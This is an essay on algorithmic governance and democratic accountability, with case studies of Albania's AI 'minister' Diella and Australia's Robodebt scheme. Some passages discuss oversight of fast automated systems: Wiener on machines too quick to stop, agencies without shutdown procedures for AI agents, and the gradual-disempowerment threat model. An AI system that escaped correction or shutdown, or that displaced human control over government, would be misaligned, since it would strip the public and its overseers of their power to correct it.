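# Algorithmic Governance, Democratic Accountability and Public Challenge to Fast Automated Decisions

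## Accountability, algorithmic governance and the problem of speed

Algorithmic governance is the use of computer programs, including artificial intelligence (AI), to make, recommend or carry out public decisions. A program may calculate a claimant's benefit, rank job seekers for help, or select tax returns for audit. Democratic accountability is the duty of those who govern to explain themselves to the public or its representatives, who can judge them and impose consequences, including removal. The two are poorly matched in speed, because programs make decisions quickly and without pause, while courts, parliaments and elections work slowly and mostly at intervals.

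Scholars use "algorithmic governance" in several ways. Gritsenko (2020), in *Algorithmic governance*, found no common definition, and Katzenbach and Ulbricht (2019), in *Algorithmic governance*, define it broadly enough to include the filtering of social media posts and the management of workers on labour platforms. The narrower sense, which covers only public decisions, is the one that raises the question of who answers to voters. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher borrows a related word from sociology, "algocracy", for governance in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part in public decisions. He uses the word neutrally, not to mean that computers have seized power.

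### An actor, a forum and the possibility of consequences

People often use "accountability" mainly as a word of praise. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the European Union, the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens compared the concept to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed defining it more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

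A benefits agency, for example, might report to a parliamentary committee how many claims it refused and why. The committee questions the figures and the reasons, then approves or condemns what it has heard, and a minister may have to resign. Bovens insists that the possibility of consequences, even if nobody imposes them, separates being held to account from merely providing information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman often has no power to punish but can still be very effective in getting people redress.

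Transparency and public participation sometimes pass for accountability but fall outside this definition. An agency that publishes its program's source code is transparent, and a forum can use that code, but publication alone obliges nobody to answer questions. Consulting the public before a launch is participation rather than accountability, which concerns past conduct. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens later distinguished accountability as a virtue, a quality of good public conduct, from accountability as a mechanism, the arrangement by which a forum calls an actor to account. An accurate and well-documented program could score highly on the virtue without any such mechanism.

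In a representative democracy, these relationships form a chain. Voters delegate authority to representatives, who in parliamentary systems delegate most of it to ministers, who delegate much of theirs to civil servants and agencies. Accountability runs in the opposite direction, with civil servants answering to ministers, ministers to parliament, and representatives to voters at the next election. Elections authorise people to govern for the coming term and let voters remove those whose record they reject, so even officials unknown to voters work under authority that voters can withdraw.

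Benefits software can do the work of the official who applies the rules at the far end of this chain, but it cannot take the official's place in the accountability relationship, because nothing counts as a consequence for software. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) describe this as the gap between answerability and accountability. Engineers can make a system answerable by logging its outputs, inspecting its logic and auditing its performance, but accountability needs someone whom others can sanction, remove or overrule. Engin and colleagues add that this someone must be human because authorisation is inherently a relationship between humans, a premise that a defender of machine rule would not accept.

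When software helps to make a decision, responsibility can be hard to assign in practice because the software's designers, buyers, operators and overseers can each blame the others. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and it existed in large bureaucracies before computers.

### Rules, predictions and agents

Programs differ in how they reach a result, and the difference affects what a person who objects has to show.

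A fixed-rule program applies steps written beforehand and does not learn from the cases it handles. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, worked this way. Its central calculation spread a person's yearly income evenly across fortnights and treated any benefit above the resulting entitlement as a debt. As Engin and colleagues recount, the scheme gradually lost its human review, hundreds of thousands of the debts later proved unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission (a public inquiry with legal powers) to establish who was accountable. The formula was simple enough that anybody who saw it could show that it gave the wrong answer for a person with irregular earnings.

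To build a predictive model, a program searches past records for patterns associated with an outcome, such as long-term unemployment. The resulting formula gives each new person a score, and officials decide what treatment each score leads to. Austria's scoring of unemployment risk, which Katzenbach and Ulbricht cite, is a public-sector example.

Objecting is harder here. A score describes people with similar records, so a job seeker who finds work within a month may still not have shown that the model is faulty. Some models, which Danaher calls non-interpretable, also combine factors in ways too complex for anyone to put into words. However, Katzenbach and Ulbricht observe that automation can expose norms as well as hide them, since whoever turns a policy into code has to spell out its assumptions. They cite the controversy over the Austrian system as an example.

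Language-model agents are newer. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to produce text in reply to instructions. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as databases and web browsers, to take a series of steps towards a goal that somebody has set. Kannan, in *What happens when AI moves from assisting to acting autonomously*, illustrates the step from model to agent with India's Kisan e-Mitra, a chatbot that answers farmers' questions about subsidy schemes. An agentic version could do more than give information, and agents elsewhere in the administration could help to verify documents and process grievances.

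According to PYMNTS's trade-press report *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall*, Virginia has used agentic AI to scan its regulatory documents and has cut permit processing times by nearly 80%. Nobody writes out an agent's steps in advance, so a person who objects to a decision has no formula to check it against and needs a record of what the agent read and did.

Government use of AI agents is easy to overstate. In MeriTalk's *Gleason Envisions AI Agent-Assisted Government Services*, Amy Gleason, administrator of the U.S. DOGE Service, says federal health department staff can use AI models to compare and analyse documents but lack agent tools.

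### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human involvement come from the debate over military drones, and Danaher carries them over to government with tax enforcement as his example. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect: the program proposes an audit, and no letter goes out until an officer signs it. With a human on the loop, the program acts by itself while a person watches and can override it, so the summonses go out and the officer may cancel one. With the human out of the loop, nobody supervises or overrides. (Danaher's own on-the-loop tax office is milder than this. His program issues summonses, but officials still choose whether to carry them out.)

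These terms describe where a person stands in the process but not what they can do there. An officer who has one minute for each file and must justify every departure from the program's proposal is only formally in the loop. Engin and colleagues call it nominal oversight when the reviewer lacks the capacity or authority to contest the output. Danaher adds that reviewers may be poorly equipped to second-guess a non-interpretable system, however much authority they have. Katzenbach and Ulbricht doubt that a simple division between in and out holds up when one looks closely at how people work with computers, partly because organisations constrain their staff as much as machines do.

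The arrangements also differ in speed. With a human in the loop, the program must wait for a person to approve its decisions. With a human on the loop, the program keeps its speed while a person monitors it, so this oversight protects people only if the person monitoring can spot an error and step in before the decision does harm.

### The right to rule and the belief in it

Legitimacy is the right to make binding public decisions. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a government has that right, which researchers can measure with surveys. That belief can be mistaken. People may think a regime is legitimate because of propaganda, or stop thinking a fair court is legitimate after a run of unpopular rulings. Bovens is describing perceived legitimacy when he writes that public account-giving can promote acceptance of government authority. A poll in which most people accepted automated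 decisions would not settle whether the decisions were legitimate. People might also distrust such decisions despite a sound philosophical argument for their legitimacy.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a decision procedure legitimate, and Danaher sorts their answers into three groups. Pure instrumentalists hold that a procedure is legitimate solely because of its results, such as less crime or greater well-being. Pure proceduralists judge the procedure itself, for instance by whether the people it affects can understand it and contribute. On mixed accounts, legitimacy depends on both the results and the procedure.

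Danaher holds that both results and procedure matter, because considering only one has odd consequences. If only results mattered, cruelty to a witness would be acceptable whenever it made the verdict more accurate. If only procedure mattered, no one could criticize a respectful process that plainly led to a bad decision.

On a purely results-based account of legitimacy, a program that reliably governed better than elected ministers would have the better claim to govern, though Danaher is not sure that anyone holds the account in so pure a form. On a procedure-based account, no record of success could be enough to give the program that claim. The mixed view involves a trade-off between results and procedure, and Danaher's argument that algocracy threatens legitimacy depends on how much participation and comprehension people lose for the sake of better results.

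### Wiener's warning

The worry about speed is older than any of these systems. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) disputed the assumption that because people make machines, people can step in at any time and change what the machines do.

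Wiener drew on modest evidence from programs that learned to play checkers and could beat the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He accepted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but argued that this may happen long after the machine has finished its task, when criticism no longer has any effect. He concluded that when a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene", people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really desire.

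A working off switch does not help someone who lacks the data to know when to use it. Wiener compared this situation to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand up because he receives no information about his body's position. In his bottle factory example, an owner who programs the factory for maximum output may go bankrupt on unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

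The sorcerer's apprentice, who has enchanted a broom to carry water, has the opposite problem. He can see the water rising, but if he had to search his master's books for the charm that stops the broom, he might drown before he found it.

Wiener had games and war in mind, so his warning needs some adjustment for government. Most administrative decisions can be legally reversed. An agency can pay next year a benefit that it refused this year, but the payment will not undo the harm the claimant suffered in the meantime, such as losing a flat. Government decisions are therefore irrevocable to varying degrees, and they become more so the longer a correction takes.

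He also thought similar trouble arises whenever two controllers act together on very different time scales, whichever is faster. This now matters because citizens have fast tools too. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 potential cases of AI-assisted surges in requests to public bodies, from 11 jurisdictions. If complaints arrive faster than officials can read them, an agency may take longer to correct a mistake even though each complainant acted sooner.

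"Speed" here conflates the time it takes to make a decision, the time it takes to notice that it is wrong, and the time it takes to correct it. Suppose a program wrongly refuses a whole class of claims, spending a second on each. One claimant may know the same day that her refusal is a mistake, but months may pass before someone who compares many cases sees the same fault in all of them, and more months before the agency changes the program. Engin and colleagues stress the delay in noticing a shared fault, because some harms, such as a steady disadvantage to one group, show up only in the aggregate.

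The time to correction runs from a system's first wrong decision until it stops making that error, including the time taken to notice it. Redress for the people already harmed is counted separately and can take even longer.

Automation speeds up decisions but does not by itself speed up the detection or correction of errors, which accumulate in the meantime. As Engin and colleagues put it, a parliament that examines a system once a session is reviewing a historical record. Detecting an error quickly also helps little if nobody has worked out how to stop the program. PYMNTS reports that more than half of US federal agencies are planning to pilot AI agents, while fewer than a third have a documented procedure for shutting one off.

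Wiener's warning suggests two solutions. One is to get the purpose right before the machine starts. If a government did that and its automated decisions were reliably good, there might be little need for accountability to guard against abuse of power or to make administrations learn from failure, which are two of the three main reasons Bovens finds for wanting it. Whether accountability was still necessary would then depend on the third reason, that it gives citizens control over those in office.

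The other option is to keep the ability to interfere. If accountability is still necessary when results are good, or if nobody can guarantee good results, people need contestation, which means challenging a decision, or the system behind it, in front of someone who can change it. How can they do that early enough for the challenge to matter?

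## Whether good results can replace answering to voters

Suppose a government put the right purpose into its software, and the software then paid the right claimants, caught tax evaders and bought hospital beds at a fair price. Elections would seem clumsy by comparison, because a voter gets one vote every few years to judge hundreds of policies and may never learn which of them helped her. The argument for replacing accountability with results starts from this comparison, although its best-known advocates have asked for less than full replacement.

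### The case for substitution

The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly gave an influential version of this argument in his 2013 essay *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation*. One of his models was the spam filter. Email providers decide what outcome they want, constantly measure whether they are getting it, and adjust the filter when spammers change tactics, rather than settling once and for all what counts as spam. O'Reilly wanted governments to regulate in the same way, which takes a deep understanding of the desired outcome, real-time measurement, rules that change with new data, and a periodic deeper check on whether the rules themselves work. Lawmakers would still set goals, rights and limits. The detailed rules would change as fast as the evidence did, and in one sense they would be more tightly controlled than a regulation that parliament approves and then doesn't review for 20 years.

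Henrik Skaug Sætra, a political theorist, went further in *A Shallow Defence of a Technocracy of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). A technocracy is government by technical experts, and Sætra imagined giving that role to an AI that could make better policy than people can. He thought politics suited such an AI because it involves so much data and so many long-run consequences. He considered the main political objections, including that legitimacy requires participation, that machines are not moral beings, and that such a government would lack transparency and accountability. He concluded that none defeats the proposal as long as people keep control over society's fundamental goals and can check the system and manage without it.

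Automation might also be fairer. Danaher reports an argument by the legal scholar Tal Zarsky that officials who decide whom to search or investigate carry implicit biases, and that a program which leaves them less discretion can protect minorities from those biases. Zarsky also suspects that some of the unease about automation comes from a privileged majority that could count on human officials to be biased in its favour. Danaher does not endorse this. Bias can enter when programmers translate a policy into steps or when they turn those steps into code. But he thinks careful designers may be able to filter some of it out, so automation could improve the fairness of a procedure as well as its results.

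O'Reilly and Sætra both leave the choice of goals to people. Their case therefore depends on how much of government is deciding how to reach those goals, which experts or machines could do. If the agency that runs the rules also carries out O'Reilly's periodic check of whether they work, the public has only the agency's word that the results are good.

### Knowing best and having authority

The philosopher David Estlund reconstructed the reasoning behind rule by those who know most, or epistocracy, in order to reject it. Danaher sets out the argument in four steps:

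1. Some outcomes are better than others whatever procedure leads to them, and the legitimacy of a public decision procedure ought to depend on those outcomes.
2. In any society, some people have better knowledge of these outcomes than others do.
3. If there are such people, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have sole or predominant authority.
4. Therefore, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when an elite of the knowledgeable holds authority.

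This becomes an argument for algorithmic rule if "people who know better" is replaced with "software that predicts better". Danaher makes that substitution by drawing on another philosopher, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who pointed out that epistocracy does not need a permanent class of wise rulers, since a group may know better only about one kind of decision and only for a while. In this broader sense, a tax office that lets a program choose whom to audit because it finds more evasion gives the program authority for the same reason an epistocrat would give it to experts.

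A pure proceduralist will reject the argument at the start by denying that outcomes confer legitimacy. Estlund objects instead to inferring authority from knowledge. A nutritionist may know what her neighbour should eat, but that gives her no right to control his diet. Estlund holds that rulers need a justification that the people they rule can understand and generally accept. Experts may fail this test even when they are right, because they may be unable to put everything they know into words or make their reasons clear to others.

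Danaher thinks software is even more likely to fail it. His main argument is short:

1. Legitimate decision procedures must allow people to participate in them and to comprehend them.
2. Growing reliance on algocratic systems limits the scope for active participation and comprehension.
3. Therefore, reliance on such systems threatens the legitimacy of decision procedures.

Danaher uses Amazon's warehouses as an illustration. People used to shelve books with books and kitchenware with kitchenware, and anyone could learn the layout. Amazon's "chaotic storage" program puts each item wherever there is room, often beside unrelated products, and workers need the program to plot a route to them. Everybody understands that the purpose is to use space efficiently, but no human could keep track of the barcodes and free shelves. Danaher fears that a series of individually sensible steps could also make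 public decisions too complex for people to follow.

Danaher argues that citizens need more than the warehouse workers' rough idea of what a program is for. In his view, a government that respects its citizens as moral equals cannot coerce them just because its system usually gets good results. They must be able to scrutinise the factors behind those results, though they do not need to follow every line of code. He leaves open how much understanding between these extremes is enough. The answer matters because a demanding standard would condemn most of modern government, while a lenient one would let many programs pass.

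The obvious remedy is to build programs that people can understand. Danaher accepts that this may be possible in principle but gives reasons why it would probably be hard. Companies protect their code as a trade secret, and agencies hide theirs so that nobody can game it. Many programs that learn from data work in ways that people cannot interpret. New programs are also built on older ones, so a decision may result from several interacting systems that no one person has examined together.

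Reliance on software tends to limit comprehension, but there are exceptions, such as Robodebt's formula. Its simplicity made the error easier to prove but did not prevent it.

Danaher argues that it would be no comfort if the real rulers were the programmers and the managers who instruct them, since that would only bring back rule by an expert elite. He adds that even the makers of some systems may not fully understand them. He does not conclude that governments should dismantle the systems, which may improve tax collection and perhaps treat people more fairly. But he calls his own conclusion somewhat pessimistic, because he doubts that human review, or any other single way of keeping people involved, would be enough by itself.

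### Whether opacity is the real problem

Voters do not understand much of existing government either. In *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, Chomanski (2022) examines Danaher's argument using empirical research on what voters and policymakers can be expected to know. He argues that the threat to legitimacy has troubling implications for social justice, but that governments also seem to have good reasons to rely on algorithms when they make policy, and he tries to resolve this tension.

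The research on political knowledge poses a problem for Danaher. Few claimants could explain how a human-run agency calculates a disability pension, and few members of parliament could either. If legitimacy requires that the people affected understand the procedure, much of the welfare state lacked it before agencies used computers. Danaher anticipates this objection and grants that citizens already defer to experts. He calls this deference a compromise that nobody should cherish, and warns that data-mining may widen the gap between experts and everyone else. That is a fair answer, but it makes his objection to algorithms a matter of degree. An agency could then defend a program by showing that claimants understand it no worse than they understood the office it replaced.

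Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity can make a government illegitimate, but only because it leads the government to violate the public's rights and its own obligations. For example, when an official hides the grounds for refusing a benefit, the wrong might be that the claimant cannot answer them. Volkov adds that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to such obligations in the relevant sense. The standards that philosophers apply to human governments would therefore have less force against rule by algorithm, and its opponents would need new arguments.

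Volkov's point changes little for existing systems. A ministry that buys a program still owes claimants reasons, and an opaque program can put the ministry in breach of that duty. The point matters for the pure case, in which an algorithm governs and no human official remains to bear such duties. Some citizens would object to a ruler without obligations, however well it performs and whether or not anyone can read its code.

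### What software could take over

Government accountability to the public serves several purposes, and software serves some of them well.

Automated systems are best at informing the public. A program can record the inputs and time of every decision, which no office of human caseworkers has ever managed, and it can publish refusal rates by district each morning. But somebody still has to choose what it records, and an agency that dislikes the figures can stop publishing them unless an outsider has a right to see them.

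Automation is nearly as promising for correcting faults. Once an agency has found one, it can change a single program overnight, whereas retraining a thousand caseworkers takes months. Software can also search for faults, for instance by flagging a sudden rise in refusals among people with irregular earnings. But it can only detect departures from a standard someone has supplied. The Robodebt program's formula was itself wrong, so a check on whether the program had applied it properly would have found no error.

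Software can help justify a decision but cannot complete the justification. A fixed-rule program can list the steps that led to a refusal, and a language model can write a fluent letter of reasons, although the letter may not match the process that produced the decision. Neither the list nor the letter establishes whether the rule is a good one. A model could also write a defence of the rule, but it has nothing at stake if the defence fails. When a parliamentary committee rejects a minister's defence, the minister has to change the policy or face political consequences for keeping it.

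That difference is starker with sanctions, because switching a program off may protect the next claimant but punishes no one. The program can keep a log showing who lowered a threshold and who approved the change, so that a court or a committee knows whom to question. Losing a contract has real consequences for a supplier, but they fall on a company run by people rather than on the program.

A program also cannot authorise anyone, including itself, though it can register voters and count ballots. A parliament can pass a law giving a program authority to decide certain cases, and can take that authority back. If good performance alone gave a program authority, as the epistocrat's argument implies, it would be unclear when the public had agreed to anything or how it could change its mind.

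The claim that machines need only handle the means runs into difficulty with the remaining job of settling which aims to pursue when people disagree.

### An accurate model and a choice of errors

Suppose a welfare agency has 10,000 claims for a housing benefit. A model estimates the probability that each claimant is ineligible, and its probabilities are exactly right, so 30% of the claimants who score 30% are ineligible. Of the claims, 6,000 score 5%, 2,000 score 30%, 1,000 score 60% and 1,000 score 95%. So 2,450 claimants are ineligible, but the agency cannot tell which ones.

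The score above which the system should refuse a claim depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let *w* be how many times worse it is to refuse an eligible person than to pay an ineligible one, and let *p* be the probability that a claimant is ineligible. The expected harm is *p* from paying the claim and *w*(1 − *p*) from refusing it, so refusing does less harm when *p* is greater than *w*/(*w* + 1). The table gives the results for three values of *w*.

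| Harm of a wrongful refusal relative to a wrongful payment | Refuse above a score of | Eligible people refused | Ineligible people paid | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter as bad | 20% | 1,850 | 300 | 2,150 |
| Equally bad | 50% | 450 | 900 | 1,350 |
| Nine times as bad | 90% | 50 | 1,500 | 1,550 |

Every row uses the same model, so the model's accuracy gives the agency no reason to prefer one row to another. Choosing the middle row because it has the fewest errors assumes that leaving a family unable to pay the rent is as bad as paying someone who did not qualify. A taxpayer who worries about fraud and a tenant who worries about eviction will disagree about *w*, even when both have the facts right.

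A better model would shrink the numbers and a perfect one would remove them, but people would still disagree about who should be eligible. Software could ask citizens what value of *w* they favour and average their answers, but somebody would have to decide whether averaging is the right way to combine them, and whether the answers of people who stand to lose their homes should count for more.

This is a problem for Sætra's division of labour, because the value of *w* looks like a technical setting but is a choice about society's goals. A benefits system contains many such settings, so people who wanted to keep control of the goals would have to monitor much of the system's technical detail. An elected parliament might not choose *w* wisely, but it does give the losing side a way to reopen the question.

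### Officials who can refuse

The comparison so far has considered only how well officials carry out decisions. Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, thinks one of their most valuable functions is to resist them. In The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, he argues that liberal democracies depend on friction. Officials argue with each other, challenge their superiors and stall decisions they oppose, judges block executive orders, and administrators demand justifications. All this makes the state slower to act on political will, and Livermore regards the delay as protection against hasty or tyrannical uses of power. He says that in a democracy even elected leaders ought to meet resistance, whereas economists usually assume that a good agent faithfully does what its principal wants.

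A perfectly obedient program removes that resistance, and the better the program, the stronger the temptation to install it everywhere. Livermore uses "algocracy" more narrowly than Danaher, for algorithms that support administration within genuinely human institutions. He warns against "algoarchy", in which a few people at the top have unbroken authority and nobody is left to object. In his view, having many isolated workers click "approve" would not prevent this, because human control would be only a formality.

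He claims that an algorithm "will always salute sharply and carry out its orders". This is not strictly true of language models, since developers train many of them to refuse certain requests. But a government that controls its own model can retrain it or buy a more compliant one. Retraining or replacing thousands of civil servants takes longer and is much harder to hide.

The reply is that friction also protects the wrong people. An official who can stall an unlawful deportation can also stall an anti-corruption reform, and a caseworker with discretion to consider a claimant's circumstances may use it to favour her own ethnic group. Human institutions are often slow, corrupt or captured by the industries they oversee, and many bureaucracies have carried out terrible orders with little resistance. Livermore concedes some of this, and thinks algorithmic procurement may be defensible in Albania,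 where corruption is a recognised problem and matching bids to requirements seems mostly technical. But he notes that procurement is also political. Contracts can bring a newly arrived community into the political system, or let local officials build alliances that challenge the governing coalition, and a program that eliminates favouritism might prevent these effects too.

That last example is uncomfortable because whether something counts as alliance-building or patronage depends largely on who is judging. Livermore's argument is more convincing where the state uses force or takes away someone's livelihood than where it buys office chairs. It supports keeping particular posts for people with the standing to object, but gives little support to keeping every post human.

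### States that need their citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes, staff the administration and fight. Citizens can strike, refuse to cooperate or leave, which gives rulers reason to keep them reasonably content even between elections. If AI came to do most of the productive work and much of the work of administration and defence, a government could finance and run itself without its population. Elections might continue, but citizens would have much less power to back up their votes.

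This argument should worry even someone who cares only about results. The case for replacing accountability with good results assumes that the system performs well. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that part of that good performance came from the state's dependence on its people, so a government that no longer depended on them might stop using its software for their benefit. This could happen without anyone seizing power or intending harm.

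The strength of this argument is uncertain. Political scientists have made a related claim about states that live off oil and so have less need to bargain with taxpayers, but Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive without that dependence. Pensioners do well in many democracies although the state needs little work from them, probably in part because they vote. But no state has yet been able to dispense with most of its workers and soldiers at once. The argument also applies only to changes across a whole economy. A program that scores housing claims does not make citizens dispensable, so a critic of that program needs a different argument.

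### Albania's AI minister

Albania appears to offer a real test of whether good results can replace answering to voters. The country has a long record of procurement scandals and wants to join the European Union by 2030, for which it must show progress against corruption. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama named an AI-powered virtual assistant called Diella to his cabinet, with responsibility for public tenders, according to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). He said that Diella would manage and award all public tenders and that they would become "100% free of corruption", according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*. Livermore puts the value of these contracts at more than a billion dollars a year. The government had the avatar tell parliament that it had no relatives to favour or friends to reward.

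Rama also made a more modest claim in El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026), where he says that the government is delegating only the fast processing of data to Diella, not final decisions. The two statements describe different systems, because a program that sorts documents for officials does not replace them as one that awards contracts would.

Diella as it exists is closer to the modest version, and may fall short even of that. It began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helps people use e-Albania, the government's online portal. *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție*, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's January 2026 summary of a New York Times article, still described Diella's practical work as helping citizens apply for public services, with the evaluation of bids to come. Besmir Semanaj, an Albanian IT expert, told the German broadcaster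 DW that there was no public evidence of an autonomous decision-maker. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, in El País (Uruguay), reports that in September 2026 the head of the Public Procurement Agency, Reida Kashta, said the project was "still in development" and that its managers had only just finished drafting the technical specifications.

So a year after the appointment, there were no results to weigh against the loss of accountability. Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reports that in early October the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, gave a new date for the use of AI in public procurement, saying it would begin within the autumn.

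A company that loses a tender will want to know why, and will want someone who can reopen the award. If an official signs the award and Diella only prepares the file, the company can challenge the official's decision as before. The government has said that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but it has yet to set out fully how the system will oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). El País (Uruguay) reports that the government has also never named a person legally responsible for the decisions. Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or enabled a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer. The Democratic Party has since taken the question of responsibility to the Constitutional Court.

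A case from the same government shows how differently accountability works with a human minister. Anti-corruption prosecutors accused Belinda Balluku, the deputy prime minister, of violating equality in public tenders and asked for her suspension. On 6 February 2026 the Constitutional Court barred her from carrying out her duties. Rama criticised the ruling and, El País reports, refused to let parliament lift her immunity. This obstructed accountability a good deal, but there was still a person to accuse and remove from office.

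Prosecutors are also investigating officials at the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which developed and runs Diella. The agency reports directly to the prime minister, Anliker notes in the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung. In December 2025 prosecutors had the agency's director and her deputy put under house arrest. They suspect senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, and have had more than €40 million in assets seized. They also suspect that somebody kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. As of August 2026 nobody had been indicted, IntelliNews reports, and Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. There is also no sign that anyone used the platform itself for wrongdoing.

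The allegations remain unproven, and they support both sides of the argument. If they are true, Albania's human procurement was as bad as advocates of automation believe, and its appeals process failed a bidder who tried to use it. But they also show why an incorruptible program would not be enough, because people still write the tender specifications, set the weight of price against quality, supply the data and control access to the system. The agency under investigation would still have controlled such a program.

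## How errors accumulate before the public can react

Diella has not yet awarded a contract, so nobody knows how long Albania would take to find and correct any mistakes Diella made. Other governments have used automated systems on enough people to show how much such delays matter.

### Volume, error rate and delay

A rough estimate takes one multiplication:

wrong decisions before a halt = decisions per week × error rate × weeks to correction

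Suppose a program makes 20,000 decisions a week and gets 20% of them, or 4,000, wrong. If the agency takes a year to correct the fault, the program will have made 208,000 wrong decisions. If it takes four days, the total is about 2,300.

Automation mostly increases the number of decisions. Engineers can lower the error rate before launch, but once a system is running, the public has more influence over how long a fault lasts. In this example, halving the error rate would prevent 104,000 wrong decisions over the year. Correcting the fault within four days would prevent nearly 206,000, even if the error rate stayed at 20% until then.

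Counting wrong decisions understates the harm of a long delay, because the people the program harms first wait longest for relief. If nobody gets relief until the agency fixes the program, people in the one-year case live with a wrong decision for 26 weeks on average, or about 5.4 million weeks in total. Doubling the delay would double both the number of people and their average wait, so the total would quadruple.

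The formula gives a false debt of $50 the same weight as one of $5,000, and a mistake that an agency can undo the same weight as one it can't. It also leaves out the effect of one decision on later ones. An agency that records a false debt may cut the person's current benefit, seize her tax refund and pass her name to a debt collector, and another program may later treat her as a risk because of the debt. The error rate is also often unknown, since an agency that believes its system works has little reason to measure it.

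### Robodebt

Robodebt, the Australian scheme that used averaged income to claim back welfare benefits, was corrected very slowly. Commissioner Catherine Holmes traced its history in the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints her overview.

The Department of Human Services had compared welfare records with tax records for years before Robodebt, but it treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Its officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, made employers supply detailed pay information.

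Under Robodebt, the tax figure was enough to create a debt unless the recipient could disprove it. The program averaged income over whatever period the employer gave, often a whole financial year, but under Australian law a person's benefit depended on what they actually earned each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and spent the second half on benefits, correctly reporting no income. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so she would appear to have hidden A$13,000.

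She could escape the debt by proving what she had earned and when. This was difficult because the department was asking about periods up to five years earlier, and its own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business. Officials had left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

Many people never responded to the department's letters, which went to former recipients at whatever address it still held. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of the people it wrote to made contact. When someone did not respond, the department averaged their income and could add a 10% penalty. Others went online and confirmed the annual income figure because it was correct, but nobody warned them that the department would use their answer to raise a debt.

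The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme dates the first pilot to April 2015. In September 2016 the department went from a limited release involving about 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 notices a week, the same number of files it had previously reviewed in a year. By 27 January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those subject to the online system.

### Years of knowing

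Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that Cabinet approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said that no new law was necessary.

The public learned of the errors soon after the full launch, when Australian media ran many stories in December 2016 and January 2017 about people with demonstrably wrong debts. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, also wrote to the minister to explain the flaw. Holmes concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point, but ministers defended it.

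The department paused the online system in January 2017 to fix operational problems, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The pause may have been brief or partial, because a Senate committee's account, Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background*, reports that about 20,000 letters a week went out between November 2016 and March 2017. The system resumed after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported in April 2017 that it complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that one senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet.

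Recipients who appealed often won. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, gave the first of five decisions that year holding that the debts were unlawful. In 431 cases the tribunal was not satisfied that averaged debts were accurate, and in 114 it accepted averaging, according to the Royal Commission's figures in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. (A minister gives 424 rather than 431 in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.)

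The department did what the tribunal ordered in each case but went on averaging everyone else's income. It could have appealed to the tribunal's higher level, whose decisions were public, but chose not to. The tribunal did not publish its lower-level decisions, so a recipient had no easy way to learn that hundreds of others had won with the same argument. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes a Federal Court judge who later said that the government could have avoided much of the hardship by heeding the rulings or appealing against them.

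Litigation in the Federal Court finally forced the department to address whether averaging could prove a debt in 2019. In the first case, Masterton, government lawyers advised that it could not. The department recalculated the debt as zero from other evidence, hoping to end the case without a ruling, but it also agreed to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. In September the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person's income had been steady over exactly the same period.

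On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. Eight days later, in a second case (Amato), the court declared with both sides' consent that averaged income could not show that a debt existed.

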